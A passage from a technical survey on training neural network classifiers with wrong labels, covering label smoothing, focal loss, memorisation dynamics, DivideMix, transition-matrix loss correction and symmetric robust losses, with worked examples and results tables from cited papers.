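q_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε / K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the recorded class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The gradient of the loss becomes p − q, which is zero when the recorded class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. Beyond that point the loss rises, so the logits stop growing even if the network classifies every training example correctly.

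*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the loss in an equivalent form, as cross-entropy plus a penalty. The penalty is ε / (1 − ε) times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. It grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero.

Label smoothing biases the optimum. For a label distribution η over K classes, the population optimum is (1 − ε)η + ε/K, so (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.68, 0.32) with ε = 0.1. The classes keep their ranking, but the probabilities no longer match η. If the bias improves calibration, it does so by offsetting the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite training set. It would worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident.

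Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared the method with temperature scaling:

| Task | ECE, plain cross-entropy | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Smoothing did almost as well, without a separate fitting step. In the translation task, it also improved the translations but worsened the cross-entropy on test data, as one might expect from a biased optimum.

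Label smoothing also made distillation, which trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher", less effective. On MNIST, an ordinary teacher with a 0.67% error rate produced a student with a 0.74% error rate. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. Smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, which removes information about which wrong classes an image resembles. Müller and colleagues saw this in the last hidden layer, where examples of each class formed tight clusters at equal distances from the other classes.

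### Does smoothing help when labels are wrong?

Smoothing noisy labels moves the population optimum further from the true label distribution. Symmetric noise at rate τ, like label smoothing, mixes the label distribution with the uniform one, with a weight of τK/(K − 1) on the uniform part. Smoothing therefore has the same effect on the optimum as adding more noise. In the ten-class example, the noisy label distribution gives the true class 0.6 and every other class 0.044. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes these to 0.55 and 0.05.

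*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) tested label smoothing by replacing 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with random classes and measuring accuracy on clean test data. Smoothing improved accuracy on all three, but only from 70.9% to 71.6% on ImageNet, where forward correction, a method that uses the noise rates, reached 73.4%.

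Smoothing also reduced the CIFAR-100 network's memorisation, or fitting of individual wrong labels, which the next section covers. With ε = 0.2, the network predicted the true class for 53% of its mislabelled training examples, up from 40%, and the wrong recorded class for 8%, down from 18%.

The explanation again lies in the difference between finite and unlimited data. With unlimited data, symmetric noise below a rate of (K − 1)/K leaves the true class the most probable, and label smoothing doesn't change the ranking, so it can neither help nor harm accuracy. With finite data, its penalty on extreme predictions makes isolated wrong labels harder to fit. Lukasik and colleagues showed that, for linear models, the penalty on its own pulls all the weights towards zero, much as weight decay does. In a two-dimensional example, they flipped 5% of the labels in one class, which pushed the boundary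 towards that class. Smoothing moved it back, and so did an ordinary penalty on large weights. They left open how to combine this account with the unlimited-data analysis, and deep networks behave in more complicated ways than linear models.

Calibration did not improve with accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-100, ECE was 11.1% without smoothing, 10.8% with ε = 0.1 and 15.6% with ε = 0.2. In distillation, a smoothed teacher produced a better student, whereas Müller and colleagues had found the opposite with clean labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, smoothing the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.1%.

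If smoothing adds noise to the target, a negative smoothing rate should remove it. With 40% symmetric noise and ten classes, the rate that restores the clean optimum is −0.8. The recorded class gets a weight of 1.72 and every other class −0.08, and averaging these weights over the noisy labels gives exactly 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, derived the general formula and tested a range of rates under symmetric noise. Their test accuracies include:

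| Training labels | ε = 0 | ε = 0.4 | ε = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 85.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise | 80.4% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% noise | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% noise | 48.0% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% noise | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing raised accuracy by about 2 points at 20% noise and 1 point at 40%, but lowered it by about 1 point at 60%. On CIFAR-100, it still helped at 60%, though less than a negative rate did. The best rates were far more negative than the formula gives. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a rate of −0.8 gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% at −6, so the population optimum is a poor guide to the best setting for a real network.

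With a negative smoothing rate, the loss on a single example has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero. This encourages the logit growth that ordinary smoothing prevents, and it can make training unstable. Wei and colleagues found that training with plain cross-entropy first and switching to a negative rate later worked much better than using a negative rate from the start.

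### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the one-hot label but gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts well:

L = −(1 − p_c)^γ log p_c

Setting γ = 0 gives plain cross-entropy. For larger γ, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

(1 − p_c)^γ − γ p_c (1 − p_c)^(γ−1) log p_c

With γ = 2, this factor is 1.22 when the recorded class has probability 0.1, 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. Easy examples therefore do almost nothing to widen the gap between the logits. The gradient never reaches zero, so the logits still grow without limit on separable data, but once the gap is large they grow at about a third of the rate under cross-entropy.

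Focal loss also has a biased optimum, and the bias can be larger than that of label smoothing. For two classes and γ = 2, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.58 when the true probability is 0.7, about 0.69 when it is 0.9, and 1 when it is 1.

Xie and colleagues compared both losses with plain cross-entropy, using a 50-layer residual network for the images and Llama 3 8B for the questions. Each cell gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

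| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% (94.6%) | 3.7% (94.8%) | 1.8% (94.4%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.2% (76.8%) | 4.0% (76.8%) | 1.8% (75.9%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.5% (64.5%) | 3.8% (63.6%) | 1.6% (62.9%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 17.2% (81.3%) | 15.2% (79.8%) | 13.0% (80.9%) |
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% (92.8%) | 3.8% (91.9%) | 4.3% (91.9%) |

Focal loss gave the best calibration of the three on four of the five datasets, but reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points. In *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), however, focal loss raised the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 78.3% to 79.6–79.8%, depending on the setting, and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10.

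Neither loss improved the language model's calibration much on ARC-Challenge. Xie and colleagues improved it more by saving a copy of the network from early in training, when its calibration was best, and adding penalties that kept later predictions close to those implied by the saved copy. This reduced ECE to 3.6%, with an accuracy of 80.9%. With a copy from late in training, ECE was 9.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from preserving the early network's lower confidence.

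## What wrong labels do to a classifier trained with cross-entropy

Wrong labels can both lower and raise a classifier's confidence. They give similar inputs different recorded labels, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is less confident than it would be with clean labels. But a network with enough parameters can fit each recorded label separately, and it then becomes confident in the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

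### The optimum under noisy labels

With noisy labels, the population optimum of cross-entropy is η̃. Under symmetric noise at rate τ, it gives class k the probability

η̃_k = (1 − τK/(K − 1)) η_k + τ/(K − 1)

In the ten-class example, this is 0.556 η_k + 0.044, so when the true class is certain, the best prediction gives it a probability of 0.6. The classes keep their ranking, but the gaps between their probabilities narrow. For example, true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.43 and 0.21. At a noise rate of 90%, all ten classes get 0.1, and above that the ranking reverses.

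With unlimited data, then, the only harm would be underconfidence about the true class, and anyone who knew the noise rate could correct that by solving the formula for η_k. With limited data, narrower gaps are harder to estimate reliably, so reaching the same accuracy takes more examples.

Unequal error rates can also change the predicted class. Suppose annotators record 30% of positive cases as negative and 10% of negative cases as positive. If an input's true probability of being positive is η, the probability of a positive label is

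η̃ = 0.7η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6η + 0.1

A case with a true probability of 0.6 therefore scores 0.46. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would label it negative, although it is more likely to be positive. The correct cut-off is 0.4, since η = 0.5 corresponds to η̃ = 0.4. A classifier that keeps 0.5 predicts the less likely class for every case with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.67, however much data it is trained on.

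If annotators flip a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives, with a + b below 1, the correct cut-off is (1 − a + b)/2, which equals 0.5 only if the two rates are equal. When they differ, a test set with the same labelling errors won't show that 0.5 is wrong, because accuracy against the recorded labels is highest there.

With more than two classes, class-dependent noise changes the most probable class when it relabels more than half of one class as another. If annotators labeled 60% of dogs as cats, the best prediction for an obvious dog would be "cat".

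### Networks can fit any labels

A large network can fit every label in its training set, even if the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained a small version of Inception, an image network, without changing the training settings. It reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 random labels and 9.8% on the test set, which is no better than guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

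*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) gives nearest-neighbour classification as the standard example of memorisation. In the ten-class example, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image would be fully confident but right only 60% of the time, assuming that image always has the same true class as the test image. Its ECE against the true classes is 0.4, the same as the population optimum's, but from overconfidence instead of underconfidence. Trained networks usually fall between the two.

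Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, slows memorisation but rarely prevents it. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with weight decay and other regularisers on. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the share of random labels a network fitted at suitable settings, with little effect on its accuracy when trained on real labels. But when Song and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise and several regularisers, including dropout, its test accuracy was still well below that of a network trained on clean labels.

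### Why wrong labels dominate late training

Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on clean validation data peaked while training accuracy was still low. Validation accuracy then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

The gradient p − y helps to explain this order. In the ten-class example, suppose the network gives the true class the same probability p on every input of that class. Each correct label pushes the true class's logit up by 1 − p, and each wrong label pushes it down by p. Weighted by the shares of correct and wrong labels, the two forces are 0.6(1 − p) and 0.4p:

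| Probability of the true class | Upward push from correct labels | Downward push from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

At the start, the correct labels have more than ten times the influence of the wrong ones. Their influence is equal once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, and training would stop there if the network had to treat all these inputs alike. If it can tell them apart, perhaps by the background of each photograph, it can keep lowering its loss by fitting each recorded label. Once it gives the true class 0.9, the wrong labels contribute six times as much to the gradient as the correct ones, so the rest of training mostly fits the wrong labels. Bounded losses limit the influence of these labels.

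Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier can go through the same two phases. Their data form two clouds of points in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples, and some of the labels are chosen by coin flip. Early in training, p − y has a similar size for every example. Most labels are correct, so the gradient points roughly along the line between the centres of the two clouds, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes of the mislabelled examples. Then p − y shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones. The classifier starts to use directions unrelated to the true classes, and there are enough of these to fit every wrong label.

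The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw the same phases in a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, and later it predicted their wrong labels.

### Does the pattern always come first?

More recent measurements show that some networks learn the true classes well before they memorise the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks). With 40% noise, after five epochs the networks predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training examples and had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels. Across noise rates from 20% to 80%, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs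 10 to 12, and the networks had fitted 96% to 98% of the wrong labels by epoch 200.

On tasks with exact rules, memorising wrong labels does not always cause visible harm. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning problems, including additions such as 3012 + 2473, with some wrong answers among the training examples. The models learned the rule first and memorised the wrong answers later. By the end, they solved new problems with near-perfect accuracy and also reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers.

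*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), another study of arithmetic, found the opposite order, with models fitting wrong labels faster than correct ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. Accuracy on new problems improved substantially only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. This happened with all three optimisers tested. Any method that treats the labels a network learns first as correct would favour the wrong ones here.

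Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, argue that a network is more robust to wrong labels if its architecture makes the true pattern easy to learn. To test this, they trained a linear model on the network's hidden features, using a small set of clean labels. Some networks with large test errors had features that predicted the true labels well. A network with poor accuracy after training on noisy labels therefore doesn't always need to be retrained in full.

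### Stopping before memorisation

The simplest way to use the delay is to stop training early. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports that a network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, at a nominal noise rate of 50%, reached a test accuracy of 79.4% at its best epoch but averaged only 57.9% over the last ten. About 45% of the labels were actually wrong, because replacement labels were drawn from all ten classes, including the true one.

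Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy overstates the benefit of early stopping, since in practice the choice needs a separate validation set. Under symmetric noise, a validation set with noisy labels can still be used. In the ten-class example, a network with true accuracy a agrees with a fraction 0.6a + 0.044(1 − a) of the noisy labels, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Networks with true accuracies of 80% and 90% therefore score 48.9% and 54.4% on the noisy labels. The better network still scores higher, but detecting the smaller gap requires a larger validation set.

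Early stopping also prevents the network from learning hard examples that have correct labels. Liu and colleagues instead let training continue and added a term to the loss for each example:

λ log(1 − (p_1 t_1 + … + p_K t_K))

Here t is a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that example, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as p and t agree more closely. On a correctly labelled example, it keeps the gradient from fading. On a mislabelled one, it counteracts the gradient from the wrong label, as long as the earlier predictions favoured the true class. With nominal symmetric noise of 40%, adding the term raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

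### Treating low-loss examples as clean

Another way to use the delay is to look for the wrong labels. Suppose that, early in training, a network gives one image's recorded label a probability of 0.8 and another's 0.02. The losses are 0.22 and 3.9, and the second label is much more likely to be wrong. Low-loss selection keeps the labels with small losses and discards or replaces the rest.

DivideMix builds a full training procedure on this idea. It trains two networks with different random starting weights:

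1. Both networks train on all the data with cross-entropy for a short warm-up, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. At the start of each later epoch, each network computes its loss on every training example. The procedure fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses and calculates the probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve. If w is at least 0.5, the example keeps its label. Otherwise it counts as unlabelled.
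3. Each network trains on the split produced by the other. If a network used its own split, a wrong label that slipped through would get a lower loss after training and look even cleaner in the next round.
4. Kept labels are softened to w times the one-hot label plus 1 − w times the network's own prediction. With w = 0.9 and a prediction of 0.7 for the recorded class, the new target for that class is 0.97. Unlabelled examples get the average prediction of both networks. The procedure then sharpens all these targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, so (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.69, 0.31).
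5. The network trains on blends of random pairs of images and their targets. It uses cross-entropy for the batch built from kept examples and squared error, which is bounded, for the batch built from unlabelled ones.

At test time, the two networks' predictions are averaged. Li, Socher and Hoi compared DivideMix with plain cross-entropy and with mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels but doesn't try to find wrong labels. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best epoch, followed by the average over the last ten:

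| Dataset and nominal noise | Cross-entropy | Mixup | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8%, 82.7% | 95.6%, 92.3% | 96.1%, 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4%, 57.9% | 87.1%, 77.6% | 94.6%, 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9%, 26.1% | 71.6%, 46.7% | 93.2%, 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7%, 37.3% | 57.3%, 46.6% | 74.6%, 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9%, 8.8% | 30.8%, 17.6% | 60.2%, 59.6% |

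DivideMix loses almost no accuracy by the end of training, so it doesn't depend on stopping at the right epoch. Finding wrong labels explains only part of its advantage over cross-entropy. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup alone provides nearly all of the gain at the best epoch. The benefit of the full procedure is much clearer at high noise rates.

The split relies on wrong labels having higher losses after the warm-up. Under class-dependent noise, with labels changed only to similar classes, the network fitted the wrong labels so quickly that most losses were near zero and the two curves couldn't separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li, Socher and Hoi solved this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up. With this penalty, DivideMix finished training at 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, compared with 72.3% for cross-entropy. But Li, Zhang and colleagues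 found that DivideMix barely helped networks with structures poorly suited to the task, and sometimes reduced their accuracy.

A high loss can also mean that an example is unusual. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) points out that where data are sparse, a rare but valid example looks much like an error. Such examples can account for the last few percentage points of accuracy and for much of a dataset's information about small groups of people. Discarding them could make a classifier worse for those groups while barely changing its average accuracy.

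It is not always clear what counts as a wrong label. If an input's label distribution is 99% one class and 1% another, a label from the rare class may be a genuine outcome. George and colleagues treat a label as wrong if its true probability is below a chosen threshold, but they acknowledge that this may be unsuitable when rare outcomes matter.

### Human errors are harder than synthetic ones

Most of these experiments used artificial noise. To compare it with human errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images, creating CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. CIFAR-100N has one new label per image. CIFAR-10N has three, which they used to build several training sets. The Aggregate set uses the majority vote, each Random set uses one of the three labels, and the Worst set uses a wrong label whenever there is one,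 which makes it noisier than a typical annotator's labels.

Workers mostly confused similar classes. For trucks and automobiles, between 25% and 30% of labels were swapped. Wei, Zhu and colleagues sorted the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five groups by appearance and found that the errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so a single transition matrix doesn't capture the whole pattern.

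They then trained networks on the human labels and on synthetic labels generated from the same transition matrix. The gap below is the accuracy with synthetic noise minus the accuracy with human noise, in percentage points:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Cross-entropy accuracy | Cross-entropy gap | DivideMix accuracy | DivideMix gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 4.4 | 95.0% | 0.0 |
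| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 6.0 | 95.2% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 9.0 | 92.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 1.2 | 71.1% | 0.7 |

Human label errors harmed cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10N much more than synthetic errors at the same rates. Wei, Zhu and colleagues also found that networks memorised the human errors more readily, which they attribute to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous images. If most of the trucks that people label as automobiles look like automobiles, a network can learn those errors as a general pattern instead of one image at a time.

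DivideMix did almost as well on human labeling errors as on synthetic noise, which is stronger evidence for it than the results on synthetic noise alone. Its gain on Clothing1M was smaller, from 69.2% accuracy with cross-entropy to 74.8%.

Some human errors change the optimum of the loss. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100N, the most common recorded label was wrong. More labels from the same workers wouldn't fix this, at least for images that most of them misread. Other labels count as errors even though they correctly describe the image. Several photographs show a man holding a flatfish, and the workers chose "man" while the official label is "flatfish".

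### Fine-tuned language models

A pretrained model already has useful features before it sees a noisy label, so one might expect it to resist wrong labels better. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from models that are now old. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping a share of the training labels:

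| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Accuracy fell only slightly with 20% of labels flipped, but by 9 to 37 points with 40% flipped. Llama 2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so individual figures in the table may be off by several points. Adding typing errors to the reviews instead of flipping labels hardly affected accuracy, even at the highest error rate.

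The same paper cites earlier work which found that parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, resist label noise better than full fine-tuning. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, which limits how much the model can memorise. But in the table, Qwen2 lost far more accuracy with a form of LoRA than GPT-2 did with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't reliable protection against label noise.

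Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, found similar drops in accuracy in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two classes, fell from 97.0% to 64.6%, close to the 60% that pure memorisation would give. On Trec, a set of questions sorted by type, it fell only from 98.6% to 90.2%. One likely reason is that Trec has more classes. The wrong labels for an input are spread over several classes, so the correct label has a larger lead than in SST-2, where they all fall on the same class.

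Low-loss selection failed even though the model still fitted correct labels before wrong ones. On SST-2 with 40% noise, 59.8% of the labels selected as clean were correct, no better than picking at random, since 60% of all the labels were correct. The results on Trec were no better. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and another implementation might do better, but they show that success on CIFAR doesn't guarantee success on a fine-tuned language model.

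Yuan and colleagues detect wrong labels with two sets of LoRA matrices. One can change freely early in training, when the model mostly learns correct labels, and the other can do so later. A label counts as clean if the first set gives it a lower loss than the second. The method also uses GPT-4o, a much larger model, to help train the detector and to relabel the rejected examples. With 40% symmetric noise, it reached 95.8% on SST-2 and 97.6% on Trec. GPT-4o alone scored 91.5% on SST-2, so much of the gain there may come from its labels. Its help is less likely to explain the Trec result, since it scored only 71.4% on that dataset.

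## Loss functions modified to tolerate wrong labels

Early stopping and DivideMix mostly keep cross-entropy as the loss and change the training around it. Another approach is to change the loss itself, so that ordinary training on noisy labels leads to the right classifier. Loss correction does this with the transition matrix T, which has to be known or estimated. Robust losses limit the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability, and don't use T.

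### Correction with a known transition matrix

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two corrections. Forward correction adds the expected labelling errors to the prediction before comparing it with the label. If the network predicts p for the true class, the recorded label should follow the distribution Tᵀp. For recorded class c, the loss is

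L = −log (Tᵀp)_c = −log(T_1c p_1 + … + T_Kc p_K)

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when Tᵀp equals the noisy label distribution η̃. Since η̃ = Tᵀη, p = η minimizes the loss, and it is the only minimizer if T is invertible. After training, the user drops T and uses p directly.

The gradient with respect to the logits is p − r, where r_k = T_kc p_k / (Tᵀp)_c. By Bayes' rule, r_k is the probability that the true class is k, given the recorded label and the network's current prediction. In the ten-class example with 40% symmetric noise, suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to the true class and 0.011 to each other class, and the recorded label is wrong. Then r is 0.79 for the true class, so the gradient on that class's logit is 0.11, compared with 0.9 under plain cross-entropy.

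Backward correction changes the losses instead of the prediction. Let ℓ be the vector of the K losses −log p_1 to −log p_K, one for each possible label. The corrected loss for recorded class c is entry c of T⁻¹ℓ. If the true class is i, the recorded label is j with probability T_ij, so the expected corrected loss is

Σ_j T_ij (T⁻¹ℓ)_j = (T T⁻¹ℓ)_i = ℓ_i

This is the loss on the clean label, so the correction is unbiased. The proof holds for any loss and any prediction, whereas forward correction guarantees only the right optimum.

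Backward correction increases the variance of the loss. In the ten-class example, T⁻¹ has 1.72 on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere, the same weights as label smoothing with a rate of −0.8. If the network gives the true class 0.9, the clean loss is 0.105. The corrected loss is −3.06 when the recorded label is correct and 4.85 when it is wrong. Averaged over the label noise, the corrected loss is also 0.105, but its standard deviation is 3.9, compared with 2.2 for uncorrected cross-entropy on the same labels. Like the loss with negative label smoothing, the corrected loss has no lower bound.

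Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on residual networks, with one run per setting. The class-dependent noise moved 60% of a class's labels to one similar class, for five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and all the classes in CIFAR-100:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 60% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 60% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.6% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 17.1% |
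| Backward, true T | 83.0% | 74.3% | 55.1% | 36.8% |
| Backward, estimated T | 86.9% | 66.7% | 51.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, true T | 87.7% | 87.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Forward, estimated T | 87.9% | 77.6% | 58.6% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix T, forward correction did almost as well under 60% class-dependent noise as cross-entropy did on clean labels (90.1% and 68.5%). Backward correction did worse than plain cross-entropy under mild noise, despite its stronger guarantee. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting T causes numerical problems or makes the loss harder to minimise.

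### Estimating the matrix

T can be estimated without any clean labels if each class has at least one "perfect example", an input that certainly belongs to it. The noisy label distribution of such an input is that class's row of T. Patrini and colleagues therefore trained a network on the noisy labels with plain cross-entropy, found the input with the highest predicted probability for each class, and used all the network's predicted probabilities for that input as the row. In most experiments they took the input at the 97th percentile instead of the highest, to avoid outliers. They then trained again with the corrected loss.

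The estimate of T requires the first network to predict the noisy label distribution accurately. A network that has memorised its labels gives the recorded class a probability near 1, so the estimated noise rates in T are close to zero.

The search can also pick examples of the wrong class. When 60% of each class is relabeled as the next class in a circle, as in CIFAR-100 above, the inputs most likely to carry label i belong to the class before i. The estimated row then describes the wrong class, which explains why accuracy fell from 68.4% with the true T to 15.9% with the estimate. In CIFAR-10, only cats and dogs swapped labels with each other, so the same mistake affected two classes and accuracy fell less.

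*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes later methods that split T into two matrices that are easier to estimate, or learn T together with the classifier. If a small set of clean labels exists, using it is simpler. For Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues estimated T by comparing clean and noisy labels for the same images. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%. Training with forward correction and then fine-tuning on the clean labels gave 80.4%.

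### Forward correction can still overfit

Forward correction doesn't stop a network from memorising the recorded labels, even when it uses the true T. *Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) gives a two-class example with 40% symmetric noise in which the true class of every input is certain. A network that predicts every true class perfectly has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.673, the entropy of (0.6, 0.4). One that memorises every recorded label has a loss of 0.511, or −log 0.6, so memorisation still lowers the training loss. The gap is wider with more classes. In the ten-class example, the losses are 1.55 and 0.511.

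Toner and Storkey's remedy is to stop the loss from falling below what an ideal network could achieve. They replace the average loss on each batch with its distance from a bound B:

|average loss − B|

When the average loss falls below the bound B, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. B is the expected loss of an ideal network under symmetric noise, so setting it requires only the noise rate, not the full noise transition matrix T. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the bound raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2% and of plain cross-entropy from 59.9% to 76.0%.

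Symmetric noise gives the highest possible B for a given noise rate, so under other kinds of noise the bound can stop training too early. On CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, cross-entropy did worse with the bound than without it. The bound also assumes that clean labels are nearly certain, an assumption Toner and Storkey consider unsuitable for fields such as medical diagnosis.

### Losses that need no noise rate

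Some losses tolerate symmetric noise without any correction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its sum over all K labels is the same constant C for every prediction:

L(p, 1) + … + L(p, K) = C

Take an input whose true class is c, with symmetric noise at rate τ. Its expected loss under noisy labels is

(1 − τ) L(p, c) + τ/(K − 1) × [sum of L(p, k) over the other classes]

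By the symmetry condition, the sum in brackets is C − L(p, c), so the whole expression becomes

(1 − τK/(K − 1)) L(p, c) + τC/(K − 1)

The noise multiplies the clean loss by a constant and adds another constant, and averaging over inputs gives the same relation for the risk. When τ is below (K − 1)/K, the multiplier is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk.

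The argument applies to each classifier separately, so it also covers small networks. For cross-entropy, by contrast, symmetric noise preserves the most probable class only if the network is flexible enough to represent η̃. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mild symmetric noise lowered the accuracy of simple models, typically linear ones, nearly to chance.

Absolute error, 1 − p_c, is symmetric because its sum over the labels is always K − 1. In the ten-class example, noise turns a clean risk R into 0.556R + 0.4. Cross-entropy is not symmetric because its sum depends on the prediction. With three classes, the sum is 3.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.22 for (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and it has no upper limit. The Brier score isn't symmetric either, but its sum always lies between K − 1 and 2K − 2, so Ghosh and colleagues expected it to be more robust than cross-entropy.

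Their experiments partly confirmed this. With 60% symmetric noise on MNIST, accuracy was 58.9% with cross-entropy, 97.7% with the Brier score and 98.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 30.8%, 52.6% and 53.3%. But on two of the four text datasets, the Brier score did slightly worse than cross-entropy at that noise rate.

The guarantee is weaker for class-dependent noise. For absolute error, it requires that some classifier achieves zero loss on clean data, and that each class is more likely to keep its label than to receive any particular wrong one. The second condition fails if annotators label 60% of dogs as cats, and no symmetric loss can then recover the right class.

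### Why absolute error trains slowly

The gradient of 1 − p_c with respect to the logits is

p_c (p − y)

which is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the predicted probability of the recorded class. This factor makes the loss robust. Suppose the network gives the true class probability p in the ten-class example and divides the rest evenly. Correct labels push the true class's logit up by 0.6 × p(1 − p), and wrong labels push it down by 0.4 × p(1 − p)/9. The correct labels have 13.5 times the influence at every value of p. Under cross-entropy, the wrong labels had six times the influence of the correct ones once p reached 0.9.

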